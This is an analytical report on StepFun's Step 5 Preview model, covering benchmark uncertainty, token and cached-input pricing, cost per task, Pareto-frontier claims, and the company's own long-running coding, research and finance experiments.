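The differences among the leading open models are too small to settle their order. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were at most three points ahead of Step 5 Preview, and GLM-5.3-Flash was two points behind it. On this evidence, any of the four could have been the best open model in September. Step 5 Preview's four-point lead over Qwen3.8 2.4T is more secure.

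Artificial Analysis's published methodology lists between one and five attempts per task, and only one for AA-Briefcase. It does not support 爱范儿's claim, offered as a reason for more confidence, that the tests were repeated more than ten times for version 4.3.2. More attempts would make the scores depend less on chance, but would not show how the model does on other tasks.

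## Price per token, cost per task and the Pareto frontier

Step 5 Preview's list prices stayed at $1.00 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens throughout the autumn. But the average cost of a task on the Intelligence Index rose from $0.71 in September to $2.35 in November, mostly because Artificial Analysis switched to longer tests. The price of cached input also doubled. StepFun's claim that the model cost an eighth as much per task as Claude Opus 5 was accurate at launch, but Claude Opus 5 was the better model. Step 5 Preview was probably on the Pareto frontier in September, and its successor displaced it in December.

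### What an agent pays for

Because a language model stores nothing between requests, an agent resends its whole history at every step, including the instructions, documents, tool results and the model's earlier output. Long tasks would be very expensive at the full input price, so many providers charge less for text they have already processed.

StepFun's *prompt cache*, a guide to some of the company's older models, explains how caching works. If a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored results for that part and processes only the rest. StepFun charged 20% of the normal price for the cached part, and in some cases the first token of the answer arrived up to 90% sooner.

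The cache discount applies only to the part of a request that matches an earlier one without a break from the first token. If an agent's instructions open with the current time, every request differs from the last almost immediately, and the customer pays full price for the whole request.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents and takes 50 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, half of them written by the model. Over the whole task the agent sends 3.45 million input tokens, but only 118,000 of them are new. The other 97% is history it has sent before. At Step 5 Preview's prices, the new input and the 50,000 output tokens together cost about $0.25, and the rest of the bill depends on the cached price:

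| Cached price per million tokens | Cost of the repeated history | Total for the task |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (no discount) | $3.33 | $3.59 |
| $0.20 (the older 80% discount) | $0.67 | $0.92 |
| $0.10 | $0.33 | $0.59 |
| $0.05 | $0.17 | $0.42 |

Comparing two models by their input and output prices alone can therefore be misleading. *GLM 5.3*, a page by the hosting company Doubleword, lists Zhipu's open model at $1.40 for input, $4.40 for output and $0.28 for cached input. The first two prices are 40% and 63% higher than Step 5 Preview's. But if GLM-5.3 used the same number of tokens on this task, it would cost $1.32, more than three times as much as Step 5 Preview at a cached price of $0.05.

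### The cached price doubled

At launch, Artificial Analysis listed a cache discount of 95%, or $0.05 per million tokens. OpenRouter showed the same $0.05 after it added the model on 8 October. Artificial Analysis's later overview of StepFun's models gives a blended price of $0.54, which requires a cached price of $0.10:

(7 × $0.10 + 2 × $1.00 + 1 × $2.70) / 10 = $0.54

With cached input at $0.05, the blend would be $0.505.

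Both prices, $0.505 and $0.54, appear to be right, but for different dates. An earlier copy of the overview lists StepFun's most expensive model at 7.9 times the price of its cheapest, Step 3.5 Flash, and later copies list it at 8.4 times. StepFun's *Pricing Details* lists Step 3.5 Flash at $0.10 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $0.30 for output, a blended price of $0.064. The $0.505 price is 7.9 times that, and the $0.54 price is 8.4 times.

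The cached price was $0.05 at launch and $0.10 by about the end of October. StepFun probably raised it. *StepFun Price* (2026), a page on the AI subscription tracker TokenPlans, links to a 29 October notice about Step 5 Preview's row in StepFun's price table. That date is when the site reread the table, so the increase may have come somewhat earlier. The increase would have made the 50-step task 40% more expensive without changing the two prices most buyers look at.

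Publishing the weights did not immediately lead other hosts to undercut StepFun. *Featherless API Pricing* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, shows that the hosting company Featherless offered the model on 16 October, the day after the release, at StepFun's prices for input and output. Its version used 4-bit weights and had a context window of 262,000 tokens instead of 1 million, so customers got less for the same price. Together AI's *StepFun Step 5 API* (2026) also lists the final Step 5 at StepFun's prices, $1.00 for input and $2.70 for output.

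StepFun also sells subscriptions, which have included Step 5 Preview since early October. Subscribers pay for a monthly allowance of credits, which each model uses up at a different rate. TokenPlans recorded that on 24 November the Flash Max plan went from $99 a month for 40 billion credits to $59 for 20 billion, so a dollar now buys 16% fewer credits.

### Where the $918 went

Running Step 5 Preview on the whole Intelligence Index cost Artificial Analysis $918.34. The model generated 160 million output tokens, which at $2.70 per million cost $432, or 47% of the bill. The other $486 went on input. If 90% of the input was cached, $486 covered about 3.4 billion input tokens, or 21 per output token.

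The median output in the model's comparison class was 90 million tokens, and Artificial Analysis called Step 5 Preview "very verbose". That label is a little harsh because the class includes non-reasoning models, which write much less, and the model's rank of 65th for verbosity implies that 64 of the 200 entries wrote more.

Step 5 Preview's long answers offset much of its price advantage. At the class's median output price of $10.00 per million tokens, the median output of 90 million tokens would cost $900. Step 5 Preview's output cost $432, which is 52% less, although its price per token is 73% lower. A model of median length would have the same output cost if it charged $4.80 per million tokens.

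For an agent the penalty is larger, because everything the model writes becomes part of the history. In the 50-step example, the agent sends a token from the first step again 49 times, once at the full input price and 48 times at the cached price. For a million such tokens, the total at a cached price of $0.05 is

$2.70 + $1.00 + 48 × $0.05 = $6.10

and at $0.10 it is $8.50. Tokens from later steps cost less, since fewer requests follow them.

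Long outputs have made models more expensive to test since the first reasoning models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's o1 generated more than 44 million tokens on seven tests, eight times as many as GPT-4o, which did not write out its reasoning. Evaluating o1 cost Artificial Analysis $2,767. Step 5 Preview generated almost four times as many tokens as o1 on a different and harder set of tests, at a third of the cost.

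### Speed

At launch, Step 5 Preview generated 99.8 tokens per second, compared with an average of 65 in its class, and ranked 41st of 200 for speed. OpenRouter's typical figure in October was 98.

Step 5 Preview's verbosity also cancels its speed advantage. Writing 160 million tokens one after another at 99.8 per second takes 445 hours. A model that wrote 90 million tokens at 65 per second would need 385 hours, so Step 5 Preview takes 16% longer despite writing over 50% faster. This comparison combines two middle values that probably don't belong to any single model, but it shows why a buyer should look at time per task as well as tokens per second.

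The model later became much faster. Artificial Analysis measured 216 to 230 tokens per second, according to a copy of its overview that probably dates from the second half of October. StepFun may have added hardware, improved its software or had fewer customers sharing the same chips. At 230 tokens per second, the 160 million tokens would take 193 hours to generate.

### From $0.71 to $2.35 per task

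The cost per task is not the total bill divided by the number of tasks. The ten tests of version 4.3 contain about 9,750 questions, steps and tasks, so simple division would give 9 cents. Artificial Analysis instead calculates an average cost for each test and combines these averages using the weights of the index:

cost per task = w₁C₁/n₁ + w₂C₂/n₂ + …

where C is the bill for a test, n is the number of tasks in it and w is its weight.

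This gives much more importance to tests with few, long tasks. AA-Briefcase (91 office projects) and AA-Omniscience (6,000 short questions) each have a weight of 15%, so an extra dollar spent on AA-Briefcase raises the cost per task 66 times as much as one spent on AA-Omniscience. That suits a buyer who wants to run agents, but someone who wants answers to short factual questions would pay far less than $0.71 for each.

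Three different values appeared within about two months:

| | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index version | 4.3 | 4.3.2 | 5.0.1 |
| Score | 44 | 44 | 29 |
| Cached price | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Cost per task | $0.71 | $1.03 | $2.35 |

The $1.03 is also a cost per task. It cannot be a price per token, because the same overview gives the blended price as $0.54. The overview shows a dash instead of this figure for the three older Flash models, which had token prices but not the full run of the index needed to calculate a cost per task. It includes cache statistics dated 26 September, but it probably dates from after the weights were released on 15 October, because it already labels Step 5 Preview as open.

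The doubled price of cached input could explain the whole increase from $0.71 to $1.03 if cached input made up $0.32, or 45%, of the original cost. Its share is 40% in the 50-step example and rises as tasks get longer. Artificial Analysis had also revised AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA by then, which may have contributed.

The jump to $2.35 has a different cause, because the blended price stayed at $0.54. Version 5 gave 30% of the weight to two new tests with long tasks, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. If the costs of the other tests did not change, tasks in the new tests must have cost $4.40 more on average than those in the tests they replaced (the $1.32 increase divided by 0.30).

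That is plausible, because the cost of an agent's work grows faster than the number of steps. Each step adds to the history, and every later step sends that history again as input. If the agent in the example took 200 steps instead of 50, it would send about 44 million input tokens. At a cached price of $0.10, the task would cost $5.30 instead of $0.59, nine times as much for four times as many steps. Terminal-Bench-Science allows up to 1,000 steps.

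The time per task also suggests that most of the $2.35 was spent on input. Artificial Analysis calculates the 17.3 minutes by dividing the output tokens by the model's overall speed. If that speed was 230 tokens per second or lower, the model produced at most about 239,000 output tokens, which would cost $0.64, or about a quarter of the total.

The cost per task, like the score, is comparable only between models tested on the same version of the index at about the same time. Artificial Analysis divides the total cost by the number of tasks attempted, so the average includes failed tasks.

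### An eighth of the cost of Claude Opus 5

智东西 gives the two numbers behind StepFun's best-known claim. In Artificial Analysis's data at launch, Step 5 Preview cost $0.71 per task and Claude Opus 5 cost $5.86, which is 8.3 times as much. Artificial Analysis ran the same tests on both models at the same time, and the costs account for verbosity because they are based on the tokens each model used.

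Artificial Analysis lists each effort setting of a model separately, but StepFun's announcement names only "Claude Opus 5", without a setting. The $5.86 most likely belongs to the setting that scored 51, the natural one to show on a chart of leading models. Lower settings normally cost less and score lower. If, for example, Opus 5 scored 47 at a lower setting for $2.50, it would cost 3.5 times as much as Step 5 Preview instead of eight times as much. A customer satisfied with 44 points has no reason to pay for Opus 5 at full effort, so the lower setting would be the fairer comparison.

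The two models also differ by seven points, more than chance can explain. Step 5 Preview gets 86% of the other model's score for 12% of the cost, but points on the index don't represent equal amounts of work, and the seven-point gap may include the tasks a customer needs.

StepFun concluded from its results that the model provided more intelligence at the same cost and the same ability at a lower cost. The comparison with Opus 5 cannot support either conclusion, because the two models differ in both ability and cost. GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 would be a better comparison for the second conclusion, because their scores were almost the same as Step 5 Preview's.

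The press sometimes shortened the claim in a confusing way. ifanr's headline, *阶跃 Step 5 Preview 发布，单次成本价格仅为 Claude Opus 5 的 1/8* (2026), refers to the "cost price" of a single use, which a reader could easily mistake for the price of one request. The article correctly describes it as the cost per task.

The ratio did not last either. If Opus 5 still cost $5.86 when Step 5 Preview reached $1.03, it was then only 5.7 times as expensive. That difference is still large, and it is probably partly due to Step 5 Preview's low number of active parameters, although prices also depend on each company's target profit margin.

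### The cost of a successful task

A failed task costs about as much as a successful one, so a cheap model that often fails may be a poor bargain. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a research note for investors, multiplies the cost of one attempt by the expected number of attempts. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so

cost per success = cost per attempt / p

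By this formula, Step 5 Preview costs less per success than Opus 5 as long as its success rate is above 12% of Opus 5's (0.71 divided by 5.86). If Opus 5 solved half the tasks on a test, Step 5 Preview would have to solve more than 6% of them to cost less per success.

A model that charges a quarter of a rival's price but needs three tries still costs 25% less in tokens than the rival, if the rival succeeds the first time. PitchBook uses this example to argue that the model is not cheaper, which is true only if failures have other costs.

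AA-Briefcase allows a stricter comparison, in which an attempt by Step 5 Preview succeeds only if judges prefer it to Opus 5's work on the same project. The two models' Elo ratings imply a 21% chance of this, so Step 5 Preview would need 4.8 attempts on average. If the cost ratio of 8.3 also holds on this test, those attempts would cost 58% as much as one attempt by Opus 5. At the later ratio of 5.7, they would cost 84% as much.

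Step 5 Preview therefore stays ahead on token costs even by this strict standard, but someone has to decide which attempt is good enough. Suppose a person spends five minutes checking each attempt, at $60 an hour. Using the average costs of $0.71 and $5.86 for illustration, Opus 5 costs $5.86 + $5.00 = $10.86, and Step 5 Preview costs 4.8 × ($0.71 + $5.00), or about $27. Step 5 Preview loses its advantage once checking costs more than about 65 cents per attempt, which pays for less than 40 seconds of that person's time.

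A model like Step 5 Preview is therefore most attractive when a computer can check its work, for example by running tests on a program. When a lawyer or an analyst must read a whole report to check it, the more expensive model may cost less overall.

The formula also makes cheap models look better than they are, because it assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. As PitchBook points out, a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it again. If a model always solves half of a company's tasks and never solves the other half, its success rate is 50% and the formula predicts two attempts per success. In reality, retrying never helps, because the model solves the first half on the first attempt and can't solve the rest.

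### The Pareto frontier in September

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model scores higher without costing more, or costs less without scoring lower. Any model off the frontier is therefore a poor choice on those two measures. StepFun referred to the idea in the title of its announcement and said that Step 5 Preview had pushed the frontier further out.

| Index version | Model | Score | Cost per task |
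|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 | 51 | $5.86 |
| 4.3 | Step 5 Preview | 44 | $0.71 |
| 5 | Step 5 | 40 | about $1.50 |
| 5 | Step 5 Preview | 29 | $2.35 |

Under version 4.3, Opus 5 scores higher and Step 5 Preview costs less, so neither model in the table excludes the other from the Pareto frontier. Under version 5, the final Step 5 scores higher and costs less than Step 5 Preview, so Step 5 Preview is not on the frontier.

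Step 5 Preview was on the frontier in September unless another model scored at least 44 at a cost of no more than $0.71. There were few candidates. GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna were cheap but scored only 42 and 38. DeepSeek's V4 Flash had list prices of $0.14 and $0.27, and Willison thought in August that an updated version might offer the best value of any model. But DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro scored only 36 under version 4.3, so V4 Flash was probably below 44 too.

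Among the models with higher scores, Opus 5 was far too expensive. GLM-5.3 was closer, but to cost less at Doubleword's prices on a task like the 50-step example, it would have had to use less than a third as many tokens as Step 5 Preview. Kimi K3 has more than four times as many parameters, so it is unlikely to have cost less. The strongest candidates are the leading American models at low effort. For instance, one of GPT-6 Astra's five listings could still have scored 44 while using very few tokens.

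StepFun's claim was probably true at launch, but it was weaker than it sounds. A new model pushes the frontier out if no existing model matches it on both measures, even if it gains only a tenth of a point or saves only a cent. The cheapest model is always on the frontier unless another model at the same price scores higher. Step 3.5 Flash, with an estimated 17 points under version 4.3.2 and a blended price of $0.06, could qualify on a chart of score against token price, although few people would want it for difficult work.

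Adding more measures makes it even easier for a model to qualify for the Pareto frontier. StepFun's text mentions ability, efficiency and cost. If a chart also included speed, an expensive model with a mediocre score could qualify just by being the fastest.

On a Pareto frontier, a one-point lead counts as a real difference, but it could come from rounding or chance, since the margin of error between two models is about three points. If GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 42 points, cost less than Step 5 Preview, a cautious buyer could reasonably see it as offering the same ability for less money.

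A model can lose its place on the Pareto frontier without changing. When Step 5 Preview's cost per task rose from $0.71 to $1.03, any model that scored at least 44 and cost between those two amounts would have displaced it. On 1 December, StepFun released the final Step 5, which scored higher and, according to EconoTimes, cost 36% less per task, so customers choosing by score and cost no longer had a reason to use the preview.

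## Long tasks, coding and finance: the tests StepFun ran

In its launch announcement, StepFun described two experiments in which Step 5 Preview worked alone for up to 24 hours. The model beat Claude Opus 5 by 3% at speeding up a program for a graphics chip and tied it at improving a small language model. Both experiments suggest that Step 5 Preview can work on a difficult problem for most of a day, but they are weak evidence that it is as capable as Claude Opus 5, because StepFun reported only one result per model. StepFun also tested the model on sets of coding, finance and research tasks, but it wrote four of those tests itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

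### What makes a test agentic

An agentic test gives a model a job, some tools and usually a time limit, and checks the result when the model stops. This differs from an exam question, which tests whether the model knows an answer or can work it out.

One task in StepFun's announcement was to build an ESP32-S3 keyboard for "vibe coding", which means programming by telling an AI what to make, so it needed voice input as well as keys. An agent that misremembers a command while working on a real board can read the error message and look up the right one, whereas in an exam the same mistake would lose the mark.

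StepFun mentioned no time limit or pass mark for the keyboard, so it was a demonstration. The company could have made it a test by deciding in advance that every key must register 100 times in a row and that voice input must still work after a restart. It could then have started the model on ten fresh boards and counted the successes.

Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. If 1% of an agent's steps contain a mistake that would ruin the task if left uncorrected, and the agent corrects none of them, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it notices and corrects half of them, it will complete the task 61% of the time.

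The harness, the software that runs the model's commands, affects the result too. If it cuts off long error messages, it may hide the line the model needs. Some testers therefore score each model together with its harness. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) does this in a coding test based on companies' private code. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored highest, at 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, but each of the eight pairs of model and harness attempted every task eight times, for a total of 640 scored attempts.

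Repeated attempts matter because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. On a small personal test site, suyoumo's *Leaderboard* (2026), StepFun's older Step 3.7 Flash tried each of 102 tasks three times. It solved 78% at least once but only 48% all three times, so on about 30% of the tasks a single attempt could have either succeeded or failed.

### Optimizing a GPU kernel

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, or GPU. Language models run the same few kernels over and over, so making one slightly faster lowers the cost of every request.

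StepFun gave Step 5 Preview 24 hours and one NVIDIA H100 chip to optimize a kernel for multi-head latent attention (MLA). This form of attention saves memory by storing a compressed version of the data about earlier tokens. Step 5 Preview itself uses a different form, GQA. The model started from a written description and worked in a loop:

1. It changed the code.
2. It ran the kernel and measured the throughput, the number of operations per second.
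3. If the new version was slower, it went back to the fastest version so far and tried something else.

After about 22 hours, Step 5 Preview reached its best result, 508 TFLOPS, or 508 trillion operations per second. Claude Opus 5 reached 493.

The kernel had to handle one text of 8,192 tokens with 64 attention heads, each working with lists of 512 numbers. If every token attends to every other, that takes about

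4 × 8,192² × 512 × 64 = 8.8 trillion operations

so Step 5 Preview's kernel would finish in 17.3 milliseconds and Claude Opus 5's in 17.8. Both kernels ran at about half of the H100's theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers, assuming they used that format.

StepFun reported no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much of the 3% lead is due to chance. If a model's results typically varied by 5% from run to run, or about 25 TFLOPS, two equally good models would differ by at least 15 TFLOPS, the size of the lead, about two thirds of the time. If the results varied by only 1%, a gap that large would appear about 3% of the time, and StepFun's claim would be fairly convincing.

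The larger variation seems more likely, because the loop never builds on a version that is slower than the best so far. For example, rearranging how a kernel stores its data may slow it down until the rest of the code is changed to match. One run might try this early, drop the change and never find the faster design, while another run of the same model might make all the changes at once and produce a much faster kernel.

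The measurements also vary a little, for instance with the chip's temperature. The highest of many measurements is likely to be a lucky one, so both models' best results are probably slightly too high. StepFun could have corrected this by retiming the two final kernels many times on the same chip.

A kernel can also seem faster because of a mistake, such as skipping some of the tokens, which reduces its work and raises its apparent throughput. The usual safeguard is to compare its output with that of a slow, trusted program on random inputs. StepFun's account of the experiment gives throughput but doesn't mention such a check.

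Repeating the experiment would have been cheap. At its launch speed of 99.8 tokens per second, Step 5 Preview can write at most 8.6 million tokens in a day, which would cost roughly $50, including input, at the average rate Artificial Analysis paid when it tested the model. Renting the chip for a day at $3 an hour would add $72. Ten runs would have cost around $1,200, although the runs with Claude Opus 5 would have cost more.

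Other testers do repeat tasks of this length. *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes 34 tasks in fields such as performance engineering and AI research. Each model attempts every task five times in the same harness, for up to 20 hours each time. The main score is the average, and the site also shows the best and worst attempts. StepFun's 508 is the best result reached during a single attempt, so it is weak evidence of what a customer should normally expect.

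The experiment is better evidence that Step 5 Preview can keep making progress on a long task. It was still finding improvements after about 22 hours, when a weaker agent might have been repeating earlier attempts. If it wrote continuously, it would have filled its context window of 1 million tokens in less than three hours, so it probably had to summarize its progress several times without losing track of what it had tried. StepFun had trained it to do this.

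### Two more problems on a maths exam

In the other long experiment, StepFun had Step 5 Preview do the work of an AI researcher. Step 5 Preview had 24 hours to raise the AIME24 score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. It had to do this through post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training. AIME24 is the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark the test.

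Step 5 Preview could call an annotator, a service connected to StepFun's production data, to help prepare training examples. The annotator was presumably a language model, since StepFun measured its use in tokens. Step 5 Preview decided how to use the annotator and change the training data, then checked the effect and tried again. Qwen's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60%. Claude Opus 5 achieved the same result but used more annotator tokens.

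AIME24 has 30 problems, so Qwen went from 16 correct answers to 18. The standard error of the first score, for a single pass through the test, is

√(0.533 × 0.467 / 30) = 0.091

or about 9 percentage points. The gain of 6.7 points is smaller than that.

Testers often run a model through AIME many times and average the scores to reduce the effect of chance. StepFun did not state how many passes it used, but it appears to have used one, because both scores correspond to a whole number of problems. With four passes, for example, the averages could also fall on quarters of a problem, and both would be whole numbers only about one time in 16. StepFun may instead have taken Qwen's most common answer to each problem over several passes, which would also give whole numbers.

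A single pass could easily produce this gain by luck. Suppose Qwen always solves 10 of the problems, never solves 8, and has an even chance on the other 12. It then gets 16 right on average, as it did before the experiment. If it took the test twice with no training in between, it would score at least two problems higher the second time in 27% of cases.

Trying many versions makes a lucky gain more likely. If Step 5 Preview trained ten versions of Qwen that were no better than the original and kept the one with the highest AIME24 score, that version would typically get two or three extra problems right by chance. StepFun called the final score a result on the official test set, which may mean that the model used other problems to choose between versions. If so, that choice would not have inflated the score, but the other concerns would remain.

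With only 30 problems, two models with the same score may also differ in ability. Using fewer annotator tokens could be a real advantage, because a good research agent should not waste an expensive resource. But this result also comes from only one run per model.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly without StepFun's annotator. The annotator also makes it harder to tell how much Step 5 Preview contributed to the improvement. If the annotator wrote worked solutions to maths problems, Qwen could have learned from them however Step 5 Preview arranged the data. Testing a simple fixed recipe with the same annotator and the same 24 hours would help show how much Step 5 Preview added. A newer exam would also help, because the 2024 problems and their answers have been public for more than two years.

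### The test sets

The rest of StepFun's evidence comes from sets of tasks. These are less dramatic than a day-long experiment, but a model has to do well on many tasks to score well.

| Test | What the model does | Who wrote it | Can outsiders repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepCodeBench | Fixes, extends and sets up software | StepFun | not without StepFun's tasks |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Makes large changes to open-source software | Datacurve | yes, and it has a public leaderboard |
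| FinStepBench (three tests) | Finds financial data, values companies, writes reports | StepFun | not without StepFun's tasks |
| FrontierFinance | Answers investment questions | outside experts | yes, with access to the questions |
| ALE-CLI | Does professional work through a command line | outside StepFun | yes, with access to the tasks |
| DRACO | Researches questions from many fields | outside StepFun | yes, with access to the tasks |

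The results chart in StepFun's announcement also includes GDPval-AA v2, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index. StepFun took those scores from Artificial Analysis, as published on 19 September, the day before the launch.

Anyone can run Step 5 Preview on the outside tests through StepFun's API. Since 15 October, testers who don't want to send StepFun their questions have been able to use the downloaded weights instead.

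### Coding: StepCodeBench and DeepSWE

StepCodeBench covers 553 code repositories, 9 types of task, 20 fields of application and 33 programming languages. A repository holds the files of a software project. The tasks include fixing bugs, adding features, reorganizing existing code and setting up the software a project needs to run. StepFun based the design on the needs of industry and users and on records of how experts work. StepFun reported that Step 5 Preview stood out for its overall success rate and its stability across different kinds of work.

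The breadth is a strength because a test limited to popular languages would not reveal that a model is excellent at Python but poor at a language that banks still use for old systems. But StepFun needs more data to support its claim of stability across languages than its claim about overall success. If each repository supplied one task, the standard error of the overall score would be at most 2 percentage points, but each language would have only about 17 tasks on average, with a standard error of up to 12 points. A model could therefore look equally good in two languages, or much better in one, by chance.

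StepFun also has an advantage on its own test, even if it kept every task out of the training data. The company trained the model on a very large number of practice tasks, which presumably reflect its view of what programmers need, and StepCodeBench reflects the same view. A rival model trained for a different kind of user would score lower on the test without necessarily being worse at programming.

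DeepSWE is a better basis for comparison because StepFun did not design it. The data company Datacurve built it from 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. A hand-written program tests the changed software and accepts any solution that behaves correctly. The agent has no internet access.

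One task, described in DeepLearning.AI's *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, involves ABS, a small programming language. In many languages, a programmer can select part of a list by giving its start and end positions. The agent has to extend ABS so that a third number sets the step, such as 2 for every second item, for both lists and text. The instructions are short, but solutions to DeepSWE tasks need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older test.

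StepFun ran DeepSWE in a harness called SWE-agent, while the public leaderboard runs every model in mini-swe-agent, a simpler related harness. Step 5 Preview's score may therefore differ from what it would get on the leaderboard. StepFun's comparison with rival models is fair if it ran them all in SWE-agent too, but if it took their scores from the leaderboard, part of any difference could come from the harness.

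StepFun also published its sampling settings, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. The model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, but only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the total. This randomness is one reason two attempts at the same task can end differently.

The DeepSWE leaderboard deals with this by running each model through the whole test four times. theanonymousone (2026) copied the June results in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*. Claude Fable 5 scored 70% (±4 points) and GPT-5.5 scored 67% (±6 points). The three-point lead was too small to settle which model was better, even after four full runs. Those margins cover only the variation between runs, and a different set of 113 tasks could change the scores by several more points.

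雷峰网 reported StepFun's claim that, in assessments by internal and outside experts, about 70% of the evaluators thought Step 5 Preview could complete coding tasks of medium to high complexity on its own. The figure is the share of evaluators who held that opinion, not the share of tasks the model completed. Evaluators could have agreed after seeing the model succeed on half of their tasks or on nearly all of them.

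### Websites, 3D models and an old railway guide

StepFun also showed Step 5 Preview making web pages, charts and 3D objects. The model created and revised the objects in Blender, a 3D graphics program, then put them into games and interactive pages that run in a browser. A program can run without errors and still show a car with its wheels in the wrong place. Because the model accepts images, it can check how its work looks and correct it.

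In one example, StepFun gave the model a 1922 travel guide to the Canton–Kowloon Railway. The model extracted information from it and built an interactive site that looks up journeys, calculates fares and shows a small train travelling along the route.

If the model misread one fare in an old table, the site's calculator would give a wrong answer with no visible sign of a problem. Comparing 50 journeys with the printed guide would give better evidence of the model's reliability than the moving train does. StepFun presented the site as a demonstration and reported no such comparison.

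### Finance: three private tests and a public one

StepFun chose finance as a main area for testing because it combines many skills. To judge a carmaker's prospects, an analyst has to read its accounts and follow battery prices and changes in regulation. The data are often incomplete, or two sources define the same figure differently. StepFun built three tests around company research, together called FinStepBench.

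LiveSearch tests whether the model can find and verify current financial information as the needs of the task change. This is useful because outdated figures can lead to errors in financial analysis. But the correct answers change as companies publish new results, so testing a rival in December would not be the same as testing Step 5 Preview in September.

CorporateValuation asks the model to turn financial data and reasonable assumptions into a consistent forecast and a valuation that someone else can reproduce. Grading this is hard, because reasonable people can disagree about the answer. In a common simple method, a company is worth

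value = yearly cash flow / (r − g)

where r is the return investors demand and g is the rate at which the cash flow grows. With a cash flow of 100 million yuan, a return of 9% and growth of 3%, the company is worth about 1.67 billion yuan. If growth is 4%, it is worth 2 billion, or 20% more. Both growth rates may be defensible. A grader can still check whether the model used the same rate throughout and whether its formulas produce the stated result, as StepFun's emphasis on consistency suggests.

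DeepResearch covers the whole process, from collecting evidence to writing a full report. It is the closest of the three to an analyst's job, and the hardest to mark, because a report can be well written and well sourced but miss the one fact that matters to an investor.

StepFun reported strong results on all three tests and on FrontierFinance, an outside test with 220 questions written by experts in six areas of investment work. It has 11,543 grading criteria, about 52 per question. Detailed criteria make marking more consistent because a grader only has to check whether a report includes, say, the correct debt figure, rather than decide whether it deserves a 7 or an 8.

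The large number of criteria can make the result look more precise than it is. Criteria on the same question aren't independent, because a model that opens the wrong annual report will miss many of them. The 220 questions are therefore a better guide to the sample size. If a model's score typically varied by 20 points from question to question, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. That is almost three times the standard error if each criterion were an independent test, which would be under half a point.

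Averages over many criteria can also hide serious errors. A report that meets 50 of 52 equally weighted criteria scores 96%, even if it missed one of the other two by confusing dollars with yuan. An investment firm would have to correct that report before using it.

### Second to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5

StepFun mainly compared Step 5 Preview with rivals on three tests: FrontierFinance, ALE-CLI and DRACO. It wrote that the model was second only to "GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5" on them and ahead of the other open models StepFun tested. 智东西 names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 among the open models that Step 5 Preview beat.

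ALE-CLI is a subset of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work across many occupations. Its tasks can be done through a command line, where an agent types instructions instead of clicking through programs. Agents' Last Exam is a sensible choice for a general working model, and StepFun's competitors use it too. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists it among the tests of computer use. But a score on the full test is not comparable with one on the command-line subset.

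*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) criticizes Agents' Last Exam for choosing its fields by their share of the economy or from an American government list of occupations. It argues that a test of the most advanced models should concentrate on the fields where those models will have the most impact, such as chip design. Kan and colleagues have a competing test to promote. Their argument also matters less for Step 5 Preview, because StepFun is selling an affordable model for everyday work, which is spread across the economy.

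DRACO tests deep research, in which an agent searches for sources on a question, compares them and writes a report. It covers several fields, so it complements the finance tests by measuring research that goes beyond finding company accounts.

StepFun's claim can be read two ways. Either only one of the two American models was ahead of Step 5 Preview on each test, or both were ahead on some of the tests. If the first reading is right and StepFun ran both models on all three tests, Step 5 Preview beat one of them on every test. That would be remarkable for a model that trailed them by nine and seven points on the Intelligence Index. The second reading would fit the index better.

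StepFun also chose which tests to emphasize. It mentioned DeepSWE and GDPval-AA v2 in a note to the same chart but did not claim second place on them. If Step 5 Preview, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were equally good, each would have a 21% chance of leading the other two on at least three of five tests, and its developer could then emphasize those. The result is still mildly encouraging, because outsiders designed the three tests StepFun emphasized and they cover quite different work.

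StepFun's statement doesn't mention any version of Claude Fable, although Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the Intelligence Index with GPT-6 Astra and was probably the better of the two at programming. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* combines several coding tests into one scale and puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164. If StepFun left Claude Fable 5.1 out, "second" means second among the models StepFun selected, and a buyer looking for the best coding agent would need to see how Step 5 Preview compares with Claude Fable 5.1.

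## From the preview to the final Step 5

StepFun released the final Step 5 on 1 December 2026, ten weeks after the preview. It scored 40 on the current version of the Intelligence Index, compared with 29 for the preview, and used less than half as many output tokens per task. The preview had been one of the most-used models on OpenRouter in October, although developers complained that its reasoning took too long. StepFun has published the preview's weights but not those of the final model.

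### What "preview" means

"Preview" has no agreed definition, but companies usually use it for a model that customers can already pay to use and that the company may soon change or withdraw. If a business has adjusted its instructions until the preview writes invoices in exactly the right format, the final version may write them slightly differently, and the software that reads them may fail.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* distinguishes legacy models, which still work but no longer get updates, from deprecated models, which have a shutdown date after which requests to them fail.

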